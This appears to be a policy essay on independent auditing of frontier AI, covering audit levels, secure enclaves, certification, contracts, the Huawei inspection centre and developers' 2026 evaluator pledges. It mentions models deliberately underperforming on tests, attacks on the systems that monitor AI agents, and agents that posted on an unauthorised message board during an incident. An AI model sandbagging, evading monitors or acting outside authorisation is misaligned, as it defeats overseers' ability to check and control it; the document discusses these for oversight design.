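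Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of 2026 and, given heavy investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. These dates look optimistic, because the outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in lasted six days, while even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. The cost figures are also loose guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

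Buck finds it odd that proposals like this one combine gathering facts with analysing evidence, and sees little reason for the people who attack a company's network to work for the organisation that judges its overall risk. The proposal doesn't require them to, because a lead auditor can hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. So the disagreement is mostly about whether one organisation should have that responsibility. It probably should, because abstraction errors are easy to make when nobody is responsible for the gaps between specialists' reports.

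Charnock and colleagues have a similar-looking scale, AL1 to AL3, but it describes only what the developer provides. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 adds a partial view of internals and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 is full access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. A law could cite either scale, but access alone doesn't produce confidence, since a checker with full access for two days may deserve less trust than one with partial access for three months.

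### Which checks public bodies should run

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It considered four factors that together make up what it calls criticality: how uncertain the risks were, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it cost to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors.

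Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI and propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that look inside a model, especially where national security is at stake. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, most security audits and standard black-box tests. The public bodies' share of the work is manageable because there are few leading developers, but it could still require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union.

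Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the work to private auditors, with governments setting minimum standards, accrediting auditors and punishing negligence. They doubt that governments can match private salaries or keep pace with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the oversight power. They think governments will probably need to be involved at AAL-4.

The nine regimes can't settle this disagreement because, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, their study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation shows the risk of delegating too much. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US aviation regulator delegated so much that Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A public body needs its own experts even when others do most of the checking, because without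 them it can't tell a good audit from a bad one.

The four components of criticality are a better guide to a model test's security needs than how far the test looks inside the model. A biology test may need only black-box access, yet its questions could be far more dangerous than anything in a study of how a model does arithmetic.

### Three cases

Suppose a government institute wants to use a secret test to find out whether a model already on sale could help someone make a biological weapon. It first has to decide whether to test the product's refusals or the model's knowledge. If it is worried about someone stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards, it should test the knowledge, which requires a version that doesn't refuse. The developer won't hand over the weights, and a leak of the test questions would spoil the test and might help a weapon maker.

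This case suits an enclave best. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* records that in the 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model but not the questions themselves. The same division would work here. The model's replies may be as hazardous as the questions, so only the institute should receive them, and the developer should get a score. Somebody else with clearance should review the questions, because a high score is easy to misread. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a pathogen test on which a high score may reflect only general knowledge of microbiology. If the model is too large for any available enclave, the institute could test it through the developer's interface, using only questions it is willing to expose, and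 make weaker claims about the result.

A check of an unreleased model's internals needs a different setting. Suppose the developer's own tests found nothing dangerous, and the remaining worry is that the model deliberately underperformed on them (sandbagging). The checker needs the model's activations, some earlier versions and perhaps permission to retrain the model slightly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. A leak could give the model to a rival or a foreign state, and a wrong answer could put a dangerous product on the market. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors would use internals to look for sandbagging.

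Researchers doing this work use the result of each measurement to design the next. In an enclave, the developer would have to approve each new program, so forty measurements could require forty approvals. A supervised room where cleared researchers from a public institute work for weeks is more practical.

The drawback of the room is that the developer can watch the researchers work. Bucknall and colleagues found the same fault in many designs for secure audits, including a 2023 proposal in which the model's owner would view and approve all the audit code. Researchers using the room could reduce the problem by withholding some prompts until they have settled on a method, then running those prompts in an enclave.

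An enclave is nearly useless for checking whether a company followed its own safety policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews on the ground that outsiders often can't tell whether companies keep to their policies. A suitable claim to check would be that, before a particular release, the company ran the tests its policy required and got approval from the person the policy names. The checker needs interviews, test logs, release checklists and records of objections. An enclave could confirm that a signed form existed on a certain date, but not that anyone had read the test results before signing it. A leak would be embarrassing and perhaps useful to competitors, but seldom dangerous, so a supervised room and a confidentiality agreement should be enough.

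An AAL-1 auditor would notice glaring gaps between the policy and the paperwork but take the company's word for much of the rest. This claim needs AAL-2, at which the auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and ask staff how the decision was really made. Stein and colleagues would assign this check to a private auditor, as would Brundage and colleagues.

The main weakness of this check is that a vague policy is easy to comply with. If a law is also meant to ensure that the policy is good enough, it has to set a standard for the policy. The auditor's report should list the commitments it covers, the records the auditor read and any requests the company refused. Otherwise the public gets what Buck calls "evidence-laundering", a conclusion that relies on facts the report doesn't state. Buck doesn't mean the term as an insult, and some secrecy is unavoidable here, but readers should know how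 much there is.

### Too little access or too much security

If policymakers demand too little access, checkers will miss dangerous abilities, and buyers will trust the model more than they would have without a check. Demanding too much security may mean the check doesn't happen at all. A law requiring AAL-4 today would demand something Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible.

A hypothetical example shows how the second mistake can be worse than the first. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. A light check through the developer's interface detects it 40 percent of the time, and every developer can undergo one. Checkers catch 8 of the 20, and the other 12 go on sale with clean reports. Now suppose the law instead demands a deep check that detects the ability 90 percent of the time but must take place in a certified enclave, and enclaves can hold only 30 percent of the models.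 If the dangerous models are spread evenly, checkers examine 6 of them and catch about 5. The 14 they never examine are probably among the largest and most capable.

If the law let developers of the larger models use a supervised room instead, and checks there detected the ability 80 percent of the time, the total would rise to between 16 and 17. The law should therefore specify the claim to be checked and the confidence required, and accept any setting where checks can reach that confidence. It should also name a fallback for when the best setting doesn't exist yet, and set a date for reviewing the fallback.

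A developer might abuse this flexibility by insisting that only the weakest setting is possible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Buck points out that this can make the assessor less credible. When the website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said they trusted the site less. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the faults it found separately from the access it was refused. A buyer or regulator can still refuse to accept either result.

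## Building, testing and certifying the secure environment

No public trial has yet put one of the largest models in an enclave, though these are the models people most want to check confidentially. Google's pilots used a small model on a single chip. Scaling that up is mostly an engineering job, but it is not obvious who should do it. Every developer and checker would share the finished environment, so none of them has much reason to pay for it alone. Developers and checkers also have to agree on rules for using it, and someone independent of both should confirm that it works as its builders claim.

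### What the money has to buy

A large model needs an enclave that covers many machines. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example would fill twenty-five chips, or four servers at the usual eight chips each, before counting the memory needed to run the model. Each server and chip has its own attestation for the parties to check, and all data passing between them has to be encrypted. One compromised server could expose whatever passes through it. Trask and colleagues also want software that hides the model's internal architecture, which a checker might otherwise infer from how the work is divided among the chips.

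Reproducible software should cost less. In Google's pilots, private signing keys kept outsiders from rebuilding the operating system. The likely remedy is to build the software first and sign it afterwards, so that anyone can compile the source and compare everything except the signature. Trask and colleagues point out that every honest rebuilder gets the same fingerprint, so a single one who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Paying three or four universities to rebuild each release would be a cheap safeguard. Replacing the proprietary parts of a model's own code is a bigger job, and only the developer's engineers can do it.

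The parties also need attestation that doesn't depend on the developer's cloud. A small non-profit can check the signed statement for itself only if it has easy-to-use tools and a current list of the fingerprints it should trust. The list has to cover the chip's firmware too. The attestation includes the firmware version in a form the machine can't falsify, so a checker can reject any machine whose firmware is below a chosen minimum version. Somebody has to choose that minimum and raise it whenever researchers find a flaw. This work is small but permanent, so a two-year grant is a poor way to fund it.

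### Paying people to break it

Researchers have published attacks on the main commercial families of enclave. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and chip makers can often fix these with an update. Others use equipment attached to a machine that the attacker physically controls, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop these.

That exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who has little reason to expect the cloud company to tamper with its own servers. It is more worrying when the developer hosts the verification exchange, because the developer has physical access to the servers and a motive to read the checker's questions. The worst outcome would be theft of the secrets inside the chip, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge would break the root of trust. A thief could then sign false attestations that let a fake enclave pass the checker's tests.

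Funders should therefore pay skilled outsiders to attack the environment repeatedly, playing each of the parties with a reason to cheat. One team would act as a developer that owns the data center and wants the questions, another as a checker that tries to get the weights through its approved program, and a third as a dishonest employee of the cloud company. The paid reviews of WhatsApp's enclaves show that companies can already commission this kind of work, and that it finds serious faults before launch.

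The list of permitted operations is the newest part of the design and deserves the most attention. It is meant to stop a party's hidden code from sending data out of the enclave, but the result is supposed to leave. If the developer receives the result and its hidden code can influence the figures, the code might be able to encode some of the questions in them. Google's pilots avoided this danger because only the checkers saw the responses, but an exchange that reports a score to both sides would lack that protection.

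Better hardware could make physical attacks much harder. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a publicly backed program costing about $30 million over three years. The program would add a second processor to AI chips to verify claims about how people use the chips. An enclosure around both would erase its secrets if someone tampered with it. The designers would work in the open so that other experts could look for weaknesses. They would build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, then leave manufacturing to industry.

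IFP argues that companies won't build this in time on their own, because none of them has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. The argument is more convincing for tamper-proof enclosures than for enclaves in general, because the chip industry developed enclaves for paying customers. The drawback is delay, since three years of research would produce only a prototype, and developers are buying enormous numbers of existing chips in the meantime. Exchanges on those chips will have to rely on cruder protection, such as locked cages, cameras, and a host that is neither the developer nor the checker.

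### Who pays now

Most of the known money for secure exchanges has come from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants. Good Ventures, which has supplied most of its funds, lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 to OpenMined for work on PySyft and secure enclaves for frontier model evaluations. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* records an earlier grant of $6 million for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced systems. Before that, OpenMined received $648,000 from a different funder, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021). The three grants total about $17.6 million, 96 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

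The same grant-maker has also backed an alternative to enclaves. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* (2025) describes a $615,000 gift for research on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a fact about a model without revealing its weights. Such a proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. But IFP calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, so they are unlikely to replace enclaves for large models soon.

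The US government has contributed expertise. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March 2026 that CAISI, the government's AI testing center within the standards agency NIST, had agreed to research private methods of evaluation with OpenMined, using PySyft. The announcement mentions no sum, and under US law an agency can contribute staff, facilities and equipment to this type of agreement but can't pay its partner. The research will inform voluntary standards, which may prove more valuable than a modest grant. But the research has broad stated purposes, including measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, so it may not focus on what safety checks of the largest models need.

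Philanthropy has been a good way to start. A foundation can pay for software that nobody would buy and can accept a high chance of failure. But it can't oblige a developer to use the result, and it rarely wants to run a service forever. Relying on one dominant funder is also risky, because a change in its priorities could end the work and its dominance could make the field look less independent than it is. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the RAND study of security regimes discussed below, although RAND's donors have no influence over its findings.

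Governments can fund the work for longer and provide cleared staff and secure buildings. But they buy slowly, and a foreign developer may not want to put its weights in an environment that American officials designed. Industry has the chips and the engineers, and only it can adapt developers' own code. But on its own it would probably build what suits developers. In the pilots, Google both hosted the enclave and vouched for it, which was convenient for everyone but is not a good permanent arrangement.

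It would be sensible for each developer to pay for adapting its own models and for the chips that run them, since those costs grow with the size of the model. Public money, topped up by foundations, would pay for what everyone shares: the open software, the independent rebuilders, the list of trusted versions and the attacks. The attackers in particular shouldn't depend for funding on the company whose machines they are trying to break.

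### One agreement in place of fifty

Even with a perfect enclave, projects would still depend on lawyers and code reviewers, whom the pilot teams identified as the main bottleneck. If 5 developers and 10 checkers all want to be able to work together, and each pair negotiates its own contract, they need 5 × 10 = 50 contracts. If they all join one common agreement instead, they need only 5 + 10 = 15 signatures. An eleventh checker would then have to sign once rather than negotiate five more contracts.

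If a separate contract cost $100,000 in legal time and joining a common agreement cost $20,000, the separate contracts would total $5 million and joining would total $300,000. These figures are illustrative, but at those prices the common agreement would save money if drafting it cost less than $4.7 million. Each check would still need a short schedule naming the model, the test and the dates. The savings shrink if few pairs want to work together. With only 12 active pairs, separate contracts would cost $1.2 million, so the common agreement would have to cost less than $900,000 to draft. A common agreement is therefore an investment in a busy market that doesn't yet exist, which is another reason not to expect the first few participants to pay for it.

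Governments have made some progress on common methods. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI testing bodies. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods and make their tests repeatable in principle, but didn't settle what evaluators should keep secret or how flexible a standard report should be. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests of models, mainly with existing sets of questions. It has no section on secure environments or contracts, so someone could still write the standard that exchanges need.

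The standard would help most with approving code. It should set a deadline for each side's review and list the acceptable reasons for refusing. It could also let reviewers reuse each other's work. Once trusted reviewers have approved a grading program, other pairs can use its fingerprint to confirm that they are running exactly the same program. Fifty pairs using that program might then need one thorough review instead of fifty hurried ones. New kinds of check and developers' hidden code would still need their own reviews.

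The contract must also specify what leaves the enclave and who receives it. It should limit the number of queries as well as the content of each answer, because a single score reveals little but thousands of small queries might together reveal a good deal about the training data. The contract should also cover the host's power to switch off the enclave. Otherwise, a developer hosting the check could end it as soon as the results began to look bad and call it a technical fault. The simplest rule is to count an unexplained shutdown as a refusal, which the checker may report.

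Liability for leaks is the hardest contract term to write. Leaked model weights could cost a developer far more than a small non-profit could pay in damages. It may also be impossible to tell whether the leak came through a flaw in the chip, a dishonest employee of the host, or a program that both sides had approved. A workable contract would hold each party responsible for its own misconduct, including any false statement about its code, up to a fixed limit. Insurance or a common fund would cover hardware failures. Leaked test questions are easier to handle, because the parties can agree in advance what it would cost to write new ones.

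The parties should agree on the rules for publication before anyone knows the result. The contract could give the developer a fixed period to point out errors and ask for the removal of specific secrets, after which the checker may publish the rest. A developer will accept this more readily if it knows which figures the checker intends to release. The parties also need a neutral panel that can settle disputes within days, because the model could be off the market before an ordinary court rules. The panel's members must be allowed to see both sides' secrets.

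### Who could certify the environment

Few checkers, and few of the people who will rely on their results, have the expertise to inspect an enclave themselves, so they need a certificate from somebody they trust. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It derives three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers from these regimes, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The study covers the protection of a developer's own systems against theft and tampering, not verification exchanges, but the bodies overseeing that protection could also certify an enclave.

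| Who would certify | Authority | Sanctions | Level of security RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute in the Department of Commerce | New act of Congress | Fines, suspended operations, public notice | High |
| A federal purchasing program that uses accredited private assessors | White House purchasing policy | Loss of authorisation for government use | Medium |
| An industry consortium that uses accredited private auditors | Members' consent | Loss of certificate, public notice | Medium-low |
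| Each developer, with government advice | None | Loss of customers' trust | Low |

The government institute would be the strongest certifier. It could send government hackers to test a developer's defences. Its penalties for the worst failures might start at $10 million and increase with each day the failure continued. However, it would need a new law, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to impose the heaviest burden on industry.

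A purchasing program could start sooner. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, already relies on accredited assessors, and the White House could extend it to AI by issuing new guidance. A developer would hire an assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. But the program could penalise developers only by withholding government business.

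An industry consortium would know the technology best. In the RAND design, it would have separate committees for writing standards, certifying companies and accrediting auditors, and a neutral panel for disputes. But its members would be writing the standards they have to meet. Mitch and colleagues also found that the industry-led regimes they studied, for electric grids and payment cards, still depended on powers that governments had authorised, which the AI industry lacks.

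The evidence against letting developers certify themselves is fairly strong. US health officials at first relied mainly on organisations to assess their own protection of patient records, but found widespread failures when they began proactive audits. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment. These cases don't prove that AI developers would behave the same way, but there is no particular reason to expect them to behave differently.

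FedRAMP, the purchasing program, looks like the best starting point for an exchange, but it would need two changes. It exists to protect the government as a customer, so its assessors would also have to test whether the environment protects the checker from the developer. The certificates would have to be easier to cancel, too. Two years is reasonable for a security plan but much too long for a claim that nobody can break a particular chip, because a new attack can make an enclave unsafe overnight. A certifier should be able to suspend every certificate for the affected chips within days.

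### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain has already run a secure facility where outsiders inspected a company's valuable secrets. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British phone companies were using equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether this endangered the national network. Huawei therefore let the centre's staff examine its products' source code.

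Huawei paid for the centre, as The Register (2015) reported, and owned it. But all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members included officials and representatives of the phone companies. The board tried to reach consensus, but if it couldn't, the government side had the final say.

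The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) moved to new premises in 2018, and both sides had to approve the building. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), British officials assessed it as sufficiently secure, and a team from Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Two assessors could certify a verification exchange in the same way, one addressing the developer's concerns and the other addressing the checker's.

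The HCSEC Oversight Board criticised Huawei even though the company funded the centre. The board was satisfied for several years, and its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reported that the centre had fulfilled its duty to assure the government that the risks were under control. The next year the board could offer only "limited assurance". In 2019 it reported no material progress on the faults it had already raised, and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cybersecurity, as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible for the defects. All its members, including those from Huawei, agreed the 2019 report.

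These reports are better evidence of the centre's independence than the formal audit is. The government paid Ernst & Young to check every year whether the centre could operate without interference from Huawei, and the firm repeatedly found that it could. But the board's rules required the chair and the deputy chair to agree on the auditor, so Huawei had a say in choosing it. The auditors also had no mandate to judge the overall arrangement or the quality of the technical work.

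Huawei could still slow the centre down. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested in 2020 arrived late, although the board saw no harm to the work. More seriously, a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would examine. The board insisted that no contract should do that. A model contract for AI checks ought therefore to set deadlines for delivering material and state clearly that the developer doesn't choose what the checker examines.

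The centre's most relevant difficulty was showing that the code it had read was the code in use. Phone networks run binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, so an inspector can read good source code while the network runs something else. The NCSC wanted the centre to build its own binary from Huawei's source code and show that it was equivalent to the one in British networks. Commsrisk, a trade website, called this one of the two main security issues in the 2018 report.

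The comparison is harder than it sounds because the binary depends on much more than the source code. A different compiler version, setting or copy of a borrowed component can change the result. Matching the two files therefore requires a complete record of how the company made the original. The board's long-running concerns about Huawei included version management, the use of a single build and control over configurations. Huawei's lack of discipline in these areas made its software worse and harder to verify.

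By 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had met the NCSC's expectations for eight product builds. The centre evaluated 24 products in that year alone. Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The inspectors already had the source code, so the delay came mainly from Huawei having to change how it made software. That took years, even with a government and several large customers pressing for it.

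An exchange faces the same problem with its own programs, so it needs reproducible builds as well as attestation. Weights are easier to match in one respect, because nobody compiles them, so two identical files always have identical fingerprints. But developers often compress a model before selling it, and they surround it with filters and instructions that they can change at any time. Requiring reproducible builds will cost much less if developers adopt them while their systems are still new.

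Finding faults was also easier than getting Huawei to fix their cause. The company repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, and rewrote some of the code behind a particularly bad group of them, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

American sanctions reduced the centre's role more than its own findings did. The United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020. To keep the centre running, its owners had to move it into a new company that was not on the sanctions list. In July 2020, the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that the new rules would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about those products. The government also ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. An AI exchange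 that relies on one country's chips and one company's cloud could lose access to either in the same way, however good its inspectors are.

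## Using promises and purchasing conditions before a law exists

Even a certified enclave is useless if the developer won't put its model in it. Huawei opened its source code to inspection so that it could keep selling equipment to British phone companies. AI developers rarely face that kind of pressure, so outside checkers mostly depend on what developers promise them.

Promised access has already led to useful findings. In 2025, US government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two previously unknown security flaws and built an attack using them that worked about half the time. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents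 inside the company. Both exposed new vulnerabilities.

Governments rely on promises too. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that in May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test new models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft presidential order allowed 90 days for such voluntary reviews, but after industry objections the version President Trump signed allowed 30. Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1. Semafor's *White house silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, which left the public unable to judge what the companies were agreeing to.

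### How to judge a promise

In a good promise, the developer names the checker, defines the access, gives the checker a right to publish, and states how long the arrangement will last and what happens if it pulls out.

If the promise names a checker, outsiders can look into that organisation's record and business ties, and the checker can complain publicly if the developer keeps it out. The promise has to list the models, records and people the checker can access, since "deep access" could describe almost anything. The checker's right to publish has to cover unfavourable findings, with redactions only for genuine secrets. If the promise states a duration, outsiders can tell whether an arrangement ended early or expired. The consequence of withdrawal is the easiest term to leave out. Instead of a fine, the developer could agree in advance that the checker may announce the withdrawal and the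 reasons for it, or that customers may cancel their contracts.

The promises seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023 did badly by this standard. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the companies had committed to security testing by independent experts but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Developers can also fall short of a precise promise. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, NPR reports. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The public knows about the missing day only because the two organizations had agreed on a number and SecureBio disclosed how many days it received.

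### The pledges of September 2026

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly matched the pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Faculty was to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators were to have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that no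 standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The White House accord followed on September 29. CNBC (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary document that Trump called "morally binding". Its six signatories promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A board committee at each company would oversee the findings.

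Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits, so she would benefit from a stricter definition, but she is right about the gap, which is much the same one reporters noticed in 2023.

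A minimum definition of independence already existed. On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business, because in December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). The accord lets each company decide for itself whether such ties matter.

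### What the companies had signed by December

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Several concern checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

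| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can examine | Extent | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture), at Anthropic | Training, decisions and staff, with access "comparable to an employee's" | Investment planned over five years | Incidents and an account of risks; no settled rules |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
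| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | One large reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, OpenAI's own alignment tests and their results, some researchers | Six weeks | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

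Apollo negotiated the most carefully drafted terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Those grounds are broad enough that a company could probably use one of them to hide something.

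These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

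The choice of topics is also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an outside check. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. His account also mentions no penalty if OpenAI ends an assessment early. OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, and they look like useful research collaborations, but they don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

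Anthropic's terms are harder to judge because it has published fewer of them. It promised the fuller access, but "comparable to an employee's" doesn't specify which systems are included. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the Accenture deal was non-exclusive and that Anthropic promised in September to announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks". Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, but it describes them as external reviews.

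Embedding does little to protect a checker's secret questions, so a better pledge would also include running a secure exchange whenever the test must stay secret.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example of how promised access works in practice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a METR contractor.

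OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put the data together, so they returned for two days in early August. In their second report, they warned that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days and gave them a fuller set. The investigators believe the additional data greatly strengthened their work. But OpenAI provided it out of goodwill and could have refused the third visit without breaking any promise.

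They saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Nobody could read all of that in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI helped by letting them send queries at unusually high rates.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's separate report on the incident before it was published and had no mandate to confirm it.

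METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free computing credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Few small organisations could pay that much for one investigation, so a checker that refuses a developer's money may still need the developer to provide computing.

The investigators had agreed at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI had the right to redact the rest, and used it to limit them to thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report had contained over 100, so they paraphrased others. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Other contracts should require the same statement, because it places little burden on a developer and warns readers when redactions may have affected their understanding of the findings.

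A month before the report came out, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, but METR thought a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

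Wijk and colleagues call their investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, imposed by law if necessary. The investigators have a point about precedent, since few companies have let outsiders into a live investigation. But six days were not enough to find out why the agents behaved as they did, and OpenAI had ruled its planned fixes out of scope from the start.

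### What buyers could require

A customer can supply the consequence that these promises lack, because it can stop paying.

Buyers already ask for some outside assurance. US agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, which uses accredited assessors. Many businesses ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as those protecting customers' data. Desai describes a new product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. The product is on the market, but that doesn't show that large buyers insist on it.

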